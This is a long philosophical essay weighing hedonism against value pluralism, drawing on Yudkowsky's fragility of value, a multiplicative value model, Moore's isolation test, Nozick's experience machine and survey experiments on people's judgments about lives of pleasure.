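Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that leaving out even one human value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind with almost all our values but not boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It would spend the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

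Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be intelligent without boredom. It would need to try new things for a while in order to learn, but once it had found the best option it was likely to find, it would have no further use for novelty and would repeat that option.

He says only that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. His examples make this plausible to someone who already shares the omitted value. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with endless repetition if each repetition felt just as good, and she could accept false feelings of discovery. She would agree with him about the unconscious discoverer, because that future contains no pleasure. The examples also don't establish his broader claim that a future must inherit human values in detail to be worth almost anything. Someone could accept all three and still think a short list of values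 would be enough.

### Multiplying the factors

Forethought makes fragility precise by modeling value as a product. In an invented example, a world gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of pleasure, friendship, knowledge, freedom and variety, and its value is the five scores multiplied together.

| World | Scores | Average score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in every way | 0.9 for all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
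| Good except for variety | 0.9 for four, 0.05 for variety | 0.73 | 0.033 |
| Mediocre in every way | 0.5 for all five | 0.50 | 0.031 |

The first world loses about 94% of its value when it loses most of its variety, which leaves it hardly better than the mediocre one. In Forethought's version, which uses five independent random scores, only a quarter of futures have a value above 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. The essay compares this with a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, which can undo most of the benefit of the rest.

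Multiplying the scores for different goods gives an optimizer a strong reason to provide some of each. This achieves what the pluralist wanted from minimums, without an arbitrary threshold. But it doesn't improve the rules for scoring each good. If the knowledge score counts true beliefs, the optimizer will still produce trivial ones, such as memorized telephone listings, along with some friendship.

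The results also depend heavily on the scale used for each factor. Suppose the variety factor is (1 + v)/2, where v is the old variety score, so that a world with no variety keeps half its value. Then the same fall in variety lowers the good world's value by only about 45%. Splitting a factor also changes the results, and nobody has a principled way to decide how many factors there are. If a knowledge score of 0.5 becomes separate scores of 0.5 for science and history, the world loses half its value. With a hundred factors, a world that scored 0.9 on every one would be worth less than 0.00003.

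Multiplication also gives zero value to any life that lacks one of the goods, which is sometimes too harsh. Hurka discusses Alexander Sarch's example of a person who can't feel pleasure or pain but achieves many remarkable things. That life is surely better than one spent joylessly watching paint dry, but if pleasure is a factor, both score zero. The model also can't easily represent worlds that are worse than nothing. If pleasure could be negative, a world full of suffering would become worse whenever its inhabitants made friends, and two negative factors would multiply to a positive value.

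Finally, the factors may not be independent, since a civilisation that takes freedom seriously may well take friendship seriously too. If all five scores were always equal, the average value would be 1/6 instead of about 1/32. The model is useful for showing how one flaw could ruin a future, but not for estimating how likely that is.

### Which theories have alien optima?

Strange optima are a problem for any explicit theory of value that somebody maximizes. Pluralists have avoided this problem mostly because they rarely state a theory in enough detail for anyone to work out what would maximize it. When they do give that detail, as with freedom or knowledge, odd results appear quickly.

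Hedonism still fares worse in two respects. Its optimum is likely to be simpler, because a hedonist needs only what pleasure requires, while a good enough pluralist formula may require something like a society. A hedonist also has less room to revise her view. If a pluralist dislikes the telephone directories, she can say she measured knowledge badly and still believe that knowledge is good. A hedonist who dislikes hedonium can reconsider how to measure pleasure, but if she objects that it contains no friends, she has to give up hedonism.

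Pluralism's flexibility allows a pluralist to add a new condition after every bad result, but doing so produces a long formula and gives little reason to expect that the next search won't find another loophole. Balancing and combining goods are safer in this respect, because philosophers defended both for reasons unrelated to optimizers. Exact thresholds and scales have much less independent support.

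She could also refuse to give a formula and rely on judgment, as people do when they weigh friendship against work. She can easily resist Sidgwick's demand for a common standard when she is advising one widower, but it is much harder when she has to tell an optimizer what to do with a galaxy, because the optimizer needs a way to rank arrangements that nobody has ever had to judge.

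## What do people judge about lives of pure pleasure?

Philosophers have often asked people to judge imaginary lives that contain a great deal of pleasure but lack friends, knowledge or freedom. If hedonism is true, such a life is no worse for lacking them. Most people disagree, but how many disagree depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### Pleasure with nothing else

Sidgwick asked his readers to consider knowledge, freedom and beauty apart from all feelings, and he expected them to find no value there. In section 55 of *Principia Ethica*, Moore replied that Sidgwick should also have asked what pleasure is worth apart from everything else. Moore thought the only safe way to judge a thing's intrinsic value was to imagine it existing entirely alone, a method now known as the isolation test.

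Sidgwick's omission matters because of what Moore called organic unity, the idea that a whole can have a value different from the sum of the values of its parts. Looking at a painting without enjoying it might be worth 0 and the enjoyment by itself 1, while looking at the painting with enjoyment is worth 10. The other 9 belongs to the combination, so the enjoyment doesn't account for all the value, even though looking without it is worth nothing. Moore suggests that people become hedonists by overlooking this. Pleasure is part of most valuable experiences, and the other parts seem worthless on their own, so people attribute all the value to the pleasure.

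Moore then applies the test to pleasure by asking readers to imagine being conscious of pleasure "and of nothing else, not even that we were conscious". He says that nobody could think this very desirable, however much pleasure there was. A hedonist has to say that it would be exactly as good as the same amount of pleasure in a full human life, so anyone who agrees with Moore has to reject hedonism. But such a state is hard to imagine, and people who try may picture somebody in a stupor, which doesn't look especially pleasant. The state may even be impossible on the attitudinal account of pleasure, because a pleasure requires someone to like something.

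Moore's other example is a heaven with no contemplation of beauty and no personal affection, whose inhabitants get the greatest possible pleasure from endless bodily indulgence of the coarsest kind. He says that Sidgwick would have to call this "a heaven indeed" and agree that all human effort should go into bringing it about. Moore thinks this conclusion is plainly false. But many of his readers would have found these pleasures disgusting, so they may have objected to the indulgence itself rather than to the absence of beauty and affection. A fairer version would use an inoffensive pleasure, such as that of a warm bath, made as intense as possible and lasting forever.

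### The experience machine

Moore's two cases leave out almost everything that makes human experience interesting. Someone might reject both because she thinks a good life needs rich and varied experiences, and still believe that only experience matters. To test that belief, we need a case in which life is as rich from the inside as anyone could want.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a life of pure pleasure. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

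Nozick suggests three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made. He then imagines two more machines to meet these complaints. One would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and the other would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He thinks people would still be dissatisfied, perhaps because they want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

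The machine therefore removes several goods at once, including real action, real friends and true beliefs. Someone who refuses it may care about only some of them. In a later version, from 1989, Nozick lets everyone you care about share the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable, but still objectionable.

The 1989 version also includes a case without a machine. A man is proud of his artistic work and happy with his family, but the critics only pretend to admire him, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick says that few of us would wish such a life on our children. The belief that his family loves him pleases the man only because he wants them to really love him.

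### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

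Unlike someone who enters the machine, someone who takes the pill keeps his home, his body and his friends, and swaps only one kind of pleasure for a stronger imitation. So if he refuses, it can't be because he dreads the tank or doesn't want to leave his family. But real discoveries are useful, and a hedonist might refuse the pill so that research continues. The widower's fugue avoids this problem, since nobody else benefits when he hears how the voices fit together. Yudkowsky would presumably still choose the fugue over a more delightful pill.

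Yudkowsky doesn't think discovery is worth much without joy. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it, which is very close to Moore's view of beauty. He also cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts, even if they would never know that somebody else had arranged it.

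### Learning that you are already in the machine

Nozick was right that most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in an experiment by Dan Weijers preferred reality when they read Nozick's 1974 scenario, as did 71% of those who read a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018). Hindriks and Douven also asked about two less disruptive options, an experience pill and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Comparing the answers can help to separate a dislike of being wired to a machine from a wish to stay in touch with reality, but only partly, because people who take a pill can go on living among their friends, and a pill that improves their functioning needn't deceive them about anything.

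People might also refuse the machine because they prefer whatever they already have. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who received a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling in a survey. They could swap at no cost, but only about 10% did.

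De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine scenario to test whether status quo bias affects people's answers. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), you were connected by mistake instead of somebody else. You can go back to your real life, or stay in the machine and forget the conversation.

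De Brigard varied what the real life was like, and 24 students read each version. When the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half chose to leave. If people cared greatly about reality, we would expect nearly all of them to choose a real life that also sounded delightful. But with only 24 students, the true share who would leave could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

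De Brigard concluded that people largely prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who go to Monaco would also lose everyone they have loved, or seem to have loved, so those who stay could reasonably be holding on to particular things they value. When he told a more varied group of people from two countries that they would have to start a new life in reality, 71% preferred to stay, compared with 59% in a similar scenario of De Brigard's.

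De Brigard's reversal also introduces the opposite bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that if people are biased toward the status quo, they will be too reluctant to enter the machine in Nozick's scenario and too reluctant to leave it in De Brigard's.

### What should Boris do?

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand one of seven scenarios each. The most carefully designed scenario concerns a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects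 on his family and on society, and say what would be best for Boris himself.

About 80 students read this version, and 54.5% chose the machine. Only 16% of the 79 students who read Nozick's original scenario said they would plug in. Weijers concluded that his own version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

The two scenarios differ in many ways, so status quo bias may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier round, Weijers compared two versions of the story about the stranger, Boris. Sixty per cent of 124 students chose the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in one, and 48% of 93 did when he hadn't. So balancing the status quo changed the result by about 12 percentage points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from judging for a stranger instead of oneself and from wording that prevents worries about the machine failing.

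Rowland noticed that Boris's life in the machine would also be much more enjoyable, so a pluralist who counts pleasure as a good could recommend the machine for that reason. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three, or 90%, said that he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

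A hedonist should think it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, and the form did not include that answer. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said in some way that reality matters in itself.

In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) objects to comparisons of this kind because of what he calls the Freebie Problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so it would be irrational to turn it down. Someone might be 95% sure that only pleasure matters and still tell Boris to choose reality, because he would lose nothing if she was right and gain something if she was wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people think reality might be worth having, but not how confident they are or how much pleasure they would give up for it.

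The results of both Boris experiments can be explained by supposing that each person thinks reality is worth some amount of pleasure, and recommends the machine only if it offers more than that. Nearly all of Rowland's participants would then put the value of reality above zero, but just over half of Weijers's students would put it below the extra pleasure that the machine gave Boris. So most people could be pluralists even though a majority recommends the machine. This comparison is rough, because Weijers's participants were students, Rowland's were online workers, and the two stories differ in other details.

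It also doesn't show which kind of pluralists they are. The 45.5% of Weijers's students who chose reality might have changed their minds if the machine had been ten times as enjoyable, as a pluralist who adds up the goods would. Or they might think no amount of pleasure could make up for an unreal life. To find out, researchers would have to keep increasing the pleasure on offer and see whether the number of refusals approached zero.

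### Do people miss reality or each other?

Nozick tried to set aside duties to others by saying that everybody can plug into the experience machine. Weijers thinks this backfired, because some readers may have worried about leading their families into a momentous decision. Weijers's own instruction to ignore the effects on other people is better, but it only excludes concern for what happens to them. A reader who follows it can still refuse the machine because she wants to be with her real husband and not a copy of him.

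*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested how much leaving family and friends behind affects people's judgments about a life of pleasure. Weijers asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, with no illness or disability. They wouldn't meet any real people inside, but they would seem to spend time with improved versions of their favourite ones. When asked what would be best for them, 58% said they should refuse. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 32% said they should refuse.

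Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. That is too precise, since a fall in the number of people who prefer something doesn't measure how much they value it. The added sentence also makes reality less pleasant, because anyone who stayed would be lonely for a while. A hedonist could therefore recommend the machine more strongly in the second story without thinking that real relationships have any value of their own. To separate the two explanations, Weijers would need to say that people who stayed would soon be as cheerful as before.

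The 32% are harder for a hedonist to explain. They preferred a world without anyone they loved to a much more enjoyable life in which they would seem to have everyone back. Some may have distrusted the machine or hoped to make new friends, but others probably wanted reality for its own sake.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a later talk, proposes a case that removes even the hope of new friends. Every other human being has gone, and you can either stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates the people you knew. Both lives would be equally pleasant and equally long. Weijers expects people to choose the simulated company, and concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. He presented this only as a thought experiment and did not survey anyone. If most people did agree with him, that would be awkward for Nozick, but it would hardly help hedonists,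 who have to say that the two lives are equally good.

De Brigard (2025) continues to defend his interpretation in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, pointing to online worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. However, users of Second Life mostly meet one another there, and their friends are real people, so they are closer to the people in Nozick's shared illusion than to somebody alone in a tank.

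### Choosing a life and judging how well it goes

Someone can refuse the machine without thinking that life inside it would be worse for her. A woman who has promised to look after her grandson may stay out because she would be ashamed to break the promise, even if she believes she would be better off inside. Or she may refuse out of fear. So asking people what they would do gives weaker evidence about well-being than asking them what would be best for someone.

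The largest survey of philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. It asked the weaker kind of question, whether they would enter the experience machine. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered said no or leaned that way, while 13% said yes. The draft that Daily Nous published for comment asked whether it is rational to enter, and PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* suggests that this might have been the better question.

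In the same survey, 13% of philosophers accepted hedonism about well-being and 53% accepted the objective list theory. The 13% who would enter the machine are not necessarily the hedonists, since a hedonist with young children, for example, has a good reason to stay out.

Philosophers refuse the machine about as often as students and members of the public who read Nozick's scenario or something like it, and they may be subject to the same biases. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Biases might explain this difference, and the paper reports evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to them.

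Researchers can avoid questions about choice by describing a life and asking how good it is. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) described a cheerful, satisfied man whose family and friends secretly despise him, like the man in Nozick's example. Participants rated his life before and after they learned about the deception. For about two thirds of participants, facts outside a person's mind made no difference to whether he was happy. They mattered more to whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life", but his state of mind affected every rating far more than his circumstances did.

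In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues found a similar pattern without using deception. They asked 1,253 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well life had gone for a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. Each person read one story, and the stories differed in his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career.

| What the story varied | Average rating when low | Average rating when high |
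|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Success | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Having the career he wanted | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All three made a difference, and happiness made the most. In a second experiment with 1,128 people, happy people without much success scored 5.0 on average, while successful but unhappy people scored 3.9. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in happiness and success may not have been equally large. The successful people also had fame and professional achievement, which aren't the goods most pluralists care about most, and one of the happy but unsuccessful people is a ballet teacher who spends her weekends bowling with friends. The result suggests that people would rather be cheerful than famous, but it is weak evidence about whether they would choose cheerfulness over friendship.

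These studies give good evidence that most people aren't strict hedonists about well-being, though this doesn't settle whether strict hedonism is true. People usually think pleasure matters a great deal, and many would accept an unreal life if it were much more enjoyable. But they also think a life can go worse in ways the person never feels.

The studies are also better evidence of what people think about implants than of what they think about hedonium. Boris in his machine still has plans, worries and what seem to be friends, and the deceived man still has a family to be proud of. Someone who thinks Boris should choose the machine could still agree with Moore that pleasure without any thoughts or apparent friends is worth very little.

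## Do extreme cases show which theory is correct?

Only a case that separates friendship from pleasure can test hedonism against pluralism. When the two occur together in ordinary life, both theories fit what people think about the widower and his choir. A man whose kitchen light comes on whenever he walks in has a similar problem. He doesn't know whether the door triggers the light or a sensor detects him, and he can't find out by walking in again. He has to push the door open with a broom and stay outside.

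Implants, experience machines and hedonium separate pleasure from the other things pluralists value, as does the ordinary case of the choir that only pretends to like the widower. Most people who consider such cases think something good is missing, although surveys show that their answers depend heavily on the wording. Pluralists say we should expect this reaction if pluralism is true, and that it would be surprising if hedonism were true.

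### How much can a judgment prove?

Suppose someone thinks hedonism and pluralism are equally likely. She considers a very pleasant life without friends and judges that it lacks something good. She thinks there was a 90% chance that she would judge this way if pluralism is true. She also needs to know how likely she was to make the same judgment if hedonism is true. We can call this the false-alarm rate, because if hedonism is true, nothing good is missing.

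If the false-alarm rate is 60%, her probability for pluralism should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, her probability should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of pluralism after the judgment |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

Hedonists usually reply, in effect, that people would probably make the judgment even if it were false. This reply doesn't require them to prove that it is false.

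If she made the same judgment about the implant, the experience machine and the false friends, the three judgments probably wouldn't be independent, because a general dislike of deception could cause false alarms in all three cases. If they were independent, with a false-alarm rate of 60% each, the probability of pluralism would reach about 77%. The 73 people who told Rowland that Boris should choose reality don't amount to 73 separate pieces of evidence, for the same reason.

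### Habits from ordinary life

In 1979 the philosopher R. M. Hare wrote that our intuitions suit ordinary cases and are "no reliable guide" to very unusual ones. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) explains why our intuitions about the experience machine might be wrong. Following Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he argues that people come to want the things that have made them happy. Deception almost always ends in suffering, so people learn to want the truth, eventually for its own sake. Because of the paradox of hedonism, they also learn not to chase happiness directly.

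On Silverstein's account, people recoil from the experience machine because life outside it has taught them that deception often hurts and that people who think only of their own happiness often fail to get it. Neither lesson holds inside the machine. Similarly, a visitor from Paris may look left before stepping into a London street, a habit that works at home but fails where the nearest traffic comes from the right.

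Silverstein's account is plausible, but it makes much difference only if it is probably true. Suppose that under hedonism the judgment against the machine is 90% likely if he is right about how our desires develop, and 10% likely if he is wrong. Someone who gives his account a 25% chance should then put the false-alarm rate at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%, which still leaves the probability of pluralism at 75%. For the rate to reach 60%, she would have to give his account a 62.5% chance. Silverstein largely leaves it to psychologists to assess the theory, and allows that happiness may not be the only source of our desires.

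In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) makes the idea more specific by proposing that when something seems good for us, we are responding to how reliably it has led to enjoyment in our own experience. Researchers could test this hypothesis, which predicts that people who have mostly suffered from learning the truth should object less to the machine than people who have mostly benefited from learning the truth.

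Fanciullo's *Do Fitting Emotions Tell Us Anything About Well-Being?* also considers a more everyday case, from the philosopher Tobias Fuchs. Jess and Ingrid both believe they are happily married, and their lives feel exactly the same, but Ingrid's husband is having an affair. Ingrid seems worse off. Fanciullo suggests this is because she, unlike Jess, probably has a lot of misery ahead of her. He then changes the story so that both marriages are unhappy and either woman would be relieved to learn of an affair. Now there seems much less reason to feel sorry for Ingrid about the affair, although her husband deceives her just as much.

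A pluralist can explain that change too. On the hybrid view, a real marriage benefits only someone who wants or enjoys it, so a woman who would be glad to be rid of hers loses little when it turns out to be a sham. To tell the explanations apart, we need a case in which Ingrid loves her husband and will never suffer from his affair. But simply saying that she never finds out may not be enough. Rawlette (2010) argues that our intuitions don't always respond to what a thought experiment stipulates, and that we have to fill in the details that would make the stipulation true.

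Suppose Ingrid and her husband die in their sleep that night, and nobody else ever knew about the affair. Anyone who still thinks the affair was a misfortune for her probably doesn't think so because they expect her to suffer. This lowers the false-alarm rate but doesn't fully answer Silverstein. A habit can persist even when people know it is useless, as when someone flinches from a snake behind glass.

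### Bad for the person, or just bad?

Silverstein also doubts that people who reject the machine are judging well-being. They may find life in it unattractive or unworthy of a human being, and mistake this for a judgment that it is bad for the person living it. He thinks these judgments may be too closely connected to separate.

This helps hedonists about well-being, but not hedonists about the value of the world. If a life in the machine is worse in some way that isn't bad for anyone, pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a world better. Someone deciding what to do with a galaxy could agree with everything Silverstein says about well-being and still have a reason not to fill it with hedonium.

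He also argues that caring about something doesn't prove that it is good for us. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everybody wants to smoke for its own sake and wants nothing else. The smokers get no pleasure from it and refuse a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well. But their desire resembles the craving of a rat at Olds's pedal, whereas people who reject the machine have usually thought about it and can give reasons. A pluralist also needs such judgments only as evidence, so it doesn't matter much that they can be wrong.

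### Does evolution explain away too much?

Crisp has used an evolutionary argument of this kind, which Fletcher (2007) describes in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*. On this account, our ancestors came to value accomplishment because people who brought back more food would have received a larger share and more esteem. They came to value honesty because it protected them from deception and helped them to understand the world. Crisp admits that this story alone doesn't refute the value of accomplishment, but he asks whether our belief in that value might be "a kind of collective bad faith".

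Fletcher answers that the same kind of evolutionary explanation can be given for why we value pleasure. Pleasure moved early humans to eat, have children and learn about their surroundings, and societies whose members valued pleasure would have had an advantage. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should also cast doubt on the value of pleasure.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) gives this sort of explanation for the hedonist's own intuitions. He compares the conscious self to a village elder, who has authority only while the villagers trust him. If his decisions keep bringing them pain, they eventually replace him or force him to change. In the same way, a self that ignored pleasure and suffering for too long would lose control of the person's behaviour. So we would expect people to give weight to pleasure and suffering whether or not these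 mattered morally.

This kind of argument helps hedonists only if it discredits the value of friendship and accomplishment but not the value of pleasure. Pluralists also think that pleasure is good, so discrediting that belief would threaten both theories. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests that the value of pleasure depends less on culture, because human beings have always sought pleasure, while some societies seem to have cared little about individual achievement. However, evolved tendencies are often universal, so this doesn't show that the belief in pleasure has a better origin. Friendship is also found everywhere, so universality doesn't favor pleasure over friendship.

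Pearce relies on experience instead. He told Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that the badness of agony is "self-intimating": someone in agony doesn't have to wonder whether it is bad. Perhaps we know in the same way that pleasure is good. If so, we know its value more directly than the value of accomplishment, and an evolutionary explanation might not undermine that knowledge. But feeling a pleasure can show us at most that the pleasure is good, which leaves open whether friendship is good too.

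In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek use evolution to challenge our tendency to favour ourselves and our children. As Crisp explains in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), they argue that natural selection explains this tendency but not the belief that everybody's good matters equally. They credit that belief to reason, a general ability that helped our ancestors survive and also lets us do mathematics. They trust an intuition most when people reach it by careful reflection, careful thinkers agree on it, and nobody has a good debunking explanation for it.

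A hedonist might try to extend this to friendship, since friends favour each other. But someone can think that friendship is good in itself and still care equally about everybody's friendships. The hedonist would also struggle to meet the requirement of agreement, because few philosophers accept hedonism even about well-being.

Crisp doesn't think the argument is selective enough for Singer and de Lazari-Radek's purpose. Evolution would produce some concern for others, and universal benevolence could be an extension of that, just as egoism could be an extension of our concern for ourselves. He also thinks that learning where a belief came from need not undermine it. If somebody told him that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 because his ancestors had to share out food, he would go on believing it. That seems right, but it makes his earlier doubts about accomplishment less troubling, because a pluralist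 who hears the story about the hunters can likewise go on valuing accomplishment.

### Was Sidgwick's cool hour any more reliable?

Sidgwick asked what knowledge and freedom would be worth without any of the feelings that accompany or follow them. His question also separates pleasure from the other goods, so if our judgments about such cases are unreliable, his may have been wrong too. In ordinary life, knowledge that neither interests nor helps anybody is usually a waste of effort, so people learn to dismiss it. They would probably dismiss it even if it had some value of its own.

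Hedonists who use Silverstein's argument against the experience machine should therefore also put less weight on the case of the woman whose friends bored her. We judge her life, too, by habits we formed in a world where people mostly enjoy their friends.

Sidgwick could say that calm reflection removes the influence of habit. Crisp made a similar claim about impartial concern, which he found "stable under reflection" in a way that favouring one's friends is not. Fletcher replies that many people think their partiality to friends and family survives reflection too. He adds that a belief's stability might be just another feature that made it useful to our ancestors. A belief that people dropped whenever they thought about it wouldn't have guided their behaviour for long.

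Sidgwick had a more general defence, which Crisp summarizes. A belief can have a cause and still be self-evident. If we had to show that a belief's causes were reliable before trusting it, we would have to justify that claim too, and so on forever. And scientists who discover the causes of our moral beliefs haven't thereby discovered what we ought to do. These points are reasonable, but they defend the pluralist's judgments as much as Sidgwick's.

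### Pleasures too great to imagine

A hedonist may say that people reject hedonium because they can't imagine how good it would be. Pleasure far beyond anything human is hard to picture, and so is a very large number of minds. Someone who tries to imagine a thousand blissful minds and then a trillion will probably picture much the same crowd both times. If she feels no more strongly about the trillion than about the thousand, her feelings are weak evidence about whether the trillion are worth a billion times as much.

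Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best experiences might be so alien that most people couldn't have them and remain who they are. They give the example of a bat, which couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Silverstein would let people try the experience machine before committing to it, which would settle many of their doubts. Nobody could try hedonium and report back, because the simplest kinds may contain nobody to remember the experience.

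Our difficulty in imagining great amounts of pleasure is a good reason to distrust a comparison between a galaxy of hedonium and a galaxy of choirs. But many of the cases against hedonism don't involve great amounts of pleasure. The widower's first implant gives him exactly as much pleasure as his friends would have, and a pleasant evening is easy to imagine. The singers who only pretend to like him are even easier to imagine. A failure of imagination therefore can't do much to raise the false-alarm rate in these cases.

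But the easy cases can't decide between pluralists who add values together and those who multiply them, because the two differ over enormous amounts of pleasure, where our judgments are least reliable. Our inability to imagine such quantities can make us underestimate the loss of a trillion friendships as well as the bliss of a trillion minds.

### Could the truth simply be strange?

Pearce told Raal that disturbing implications don't make a moral theory false. He said that quantum mechanics is deeply counterintuitive, and that the correct theory of ethics, if there is one, may be too.

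The comparison with quantum mechanics shows that strangeness alone doesn't refute a theory. But physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it correctly predicted experimental results, including many that older theories got wrong. The old and new theories make almost identical predictions about a tennis ball, so physicists had to study light, atoms and electrons, where the predictions differ. The comparison therefore supports using cases where hedonism and pluralism diverge. Its weakness is that ethics has no instrument like a particle detector. If people's judgments about hedonium don't count as evidence, it isn't clear what would take the place of experimental results.

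Hedonism needs only one kind of good, and this simplicity may be a reason to give it a higher probability at the start. If someone began at 70%, a judgment against hedonism with a false-alarm rate of 60% would lower that to about 61%. But simplicity doesn't explain why people would reject hedonism if it were true, so it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

Pearce takes his own reactions to extreme cases seriously. He imagines a genie who offers someone ever-growing pleasure in return for another person's suffering, which also grows very fast but not as fast as the pleasure. A classical utilitarian has to accept the offer, which Pearce calls "morally obscene". He also says that thought experiments are crucial in ethics, unlike in science, and that part of him thinks anyone who won't accept all the implications of a theory needs a better one. He is surely right to take his reaction to the genie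 seriously, but then a pluralist is entitled to do the same with their reaction to hedonium.

### Do rival theories look any better?

Pearce also says that every value system has some deeply counterintuitive implications, including his own. He is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to ending suffering over creating happiness. Taken strictly, this view seems to favour painlessly destroying a blissful civilisation to prevent a single pinprick. Pearce tries to avoid this conclusion by arguing that people would suffer far more from the fear of destruction than from the pinprick, though he admits that the argument needs more work.

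Alexander generalizes the point in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He thinks any moral rule, followed far enough, will conflict with large parts of what people mean by morality. Pluralist formulas also have strange results, such as galaxies of memorized telephone directories. If every theory looks repugnant at its extreme, the true one does too, so a hedonist needn't worry that hers does.

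The record of failed theories doesn't show whether the true theory of value would also have repugnant implications. Suppose philosophers have proposed ten complete theories of value, and all ten lead to something repugnant. At most one of them is true, so at least nine are false, and the tenth might be false as well. We would expect false theories to go wrong somewhere, whether or not the true theory does.

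Nor does the case against hedonism depend on what happens when somebody maximizes pleasure. Nobody is maximizing anything when the choir deceives the widower.

However, the hedonist can reasonably question how much the extreme cases support pluralism. Pluralism covers many different views, and not all of them predict that people will reject hedonium. If producing pleasure directly is efficient enough, a pluralist who adds up the values of different goods will agree with the hedonist that it is mistaken to judge a galaxy of hedonium worse than a galaxy of people with friends.

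Suppose someone gives hedonism a probability of 50%, and adding pluralism and multiplying pluralism 25% each. If the false-alarm rate is 60%, and she is 90% likely to make the judgment if multiplying pluralism is true, her probabilities after making it should be as follows.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 50% | 44% |
| Adding pluralism | 25% | 22% |
| Multiplying pluralism | 25% | 33% |

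Pluralism as a whole rises only to about 56%, and adding pluralism falls along with hedonism. Cases with equal amounts of pleasure, such as the original implant, are better for separating hedonism from adding pluralism.

### If there are facts about value

So far, a false alarm has meant a judgment that conflicts with the facts about what is good. Moral realists believe that such facts exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this. Many of them are subjectivists, who hold that what is good depends on people's attitudes, perhaps those they would have after careful reflection.

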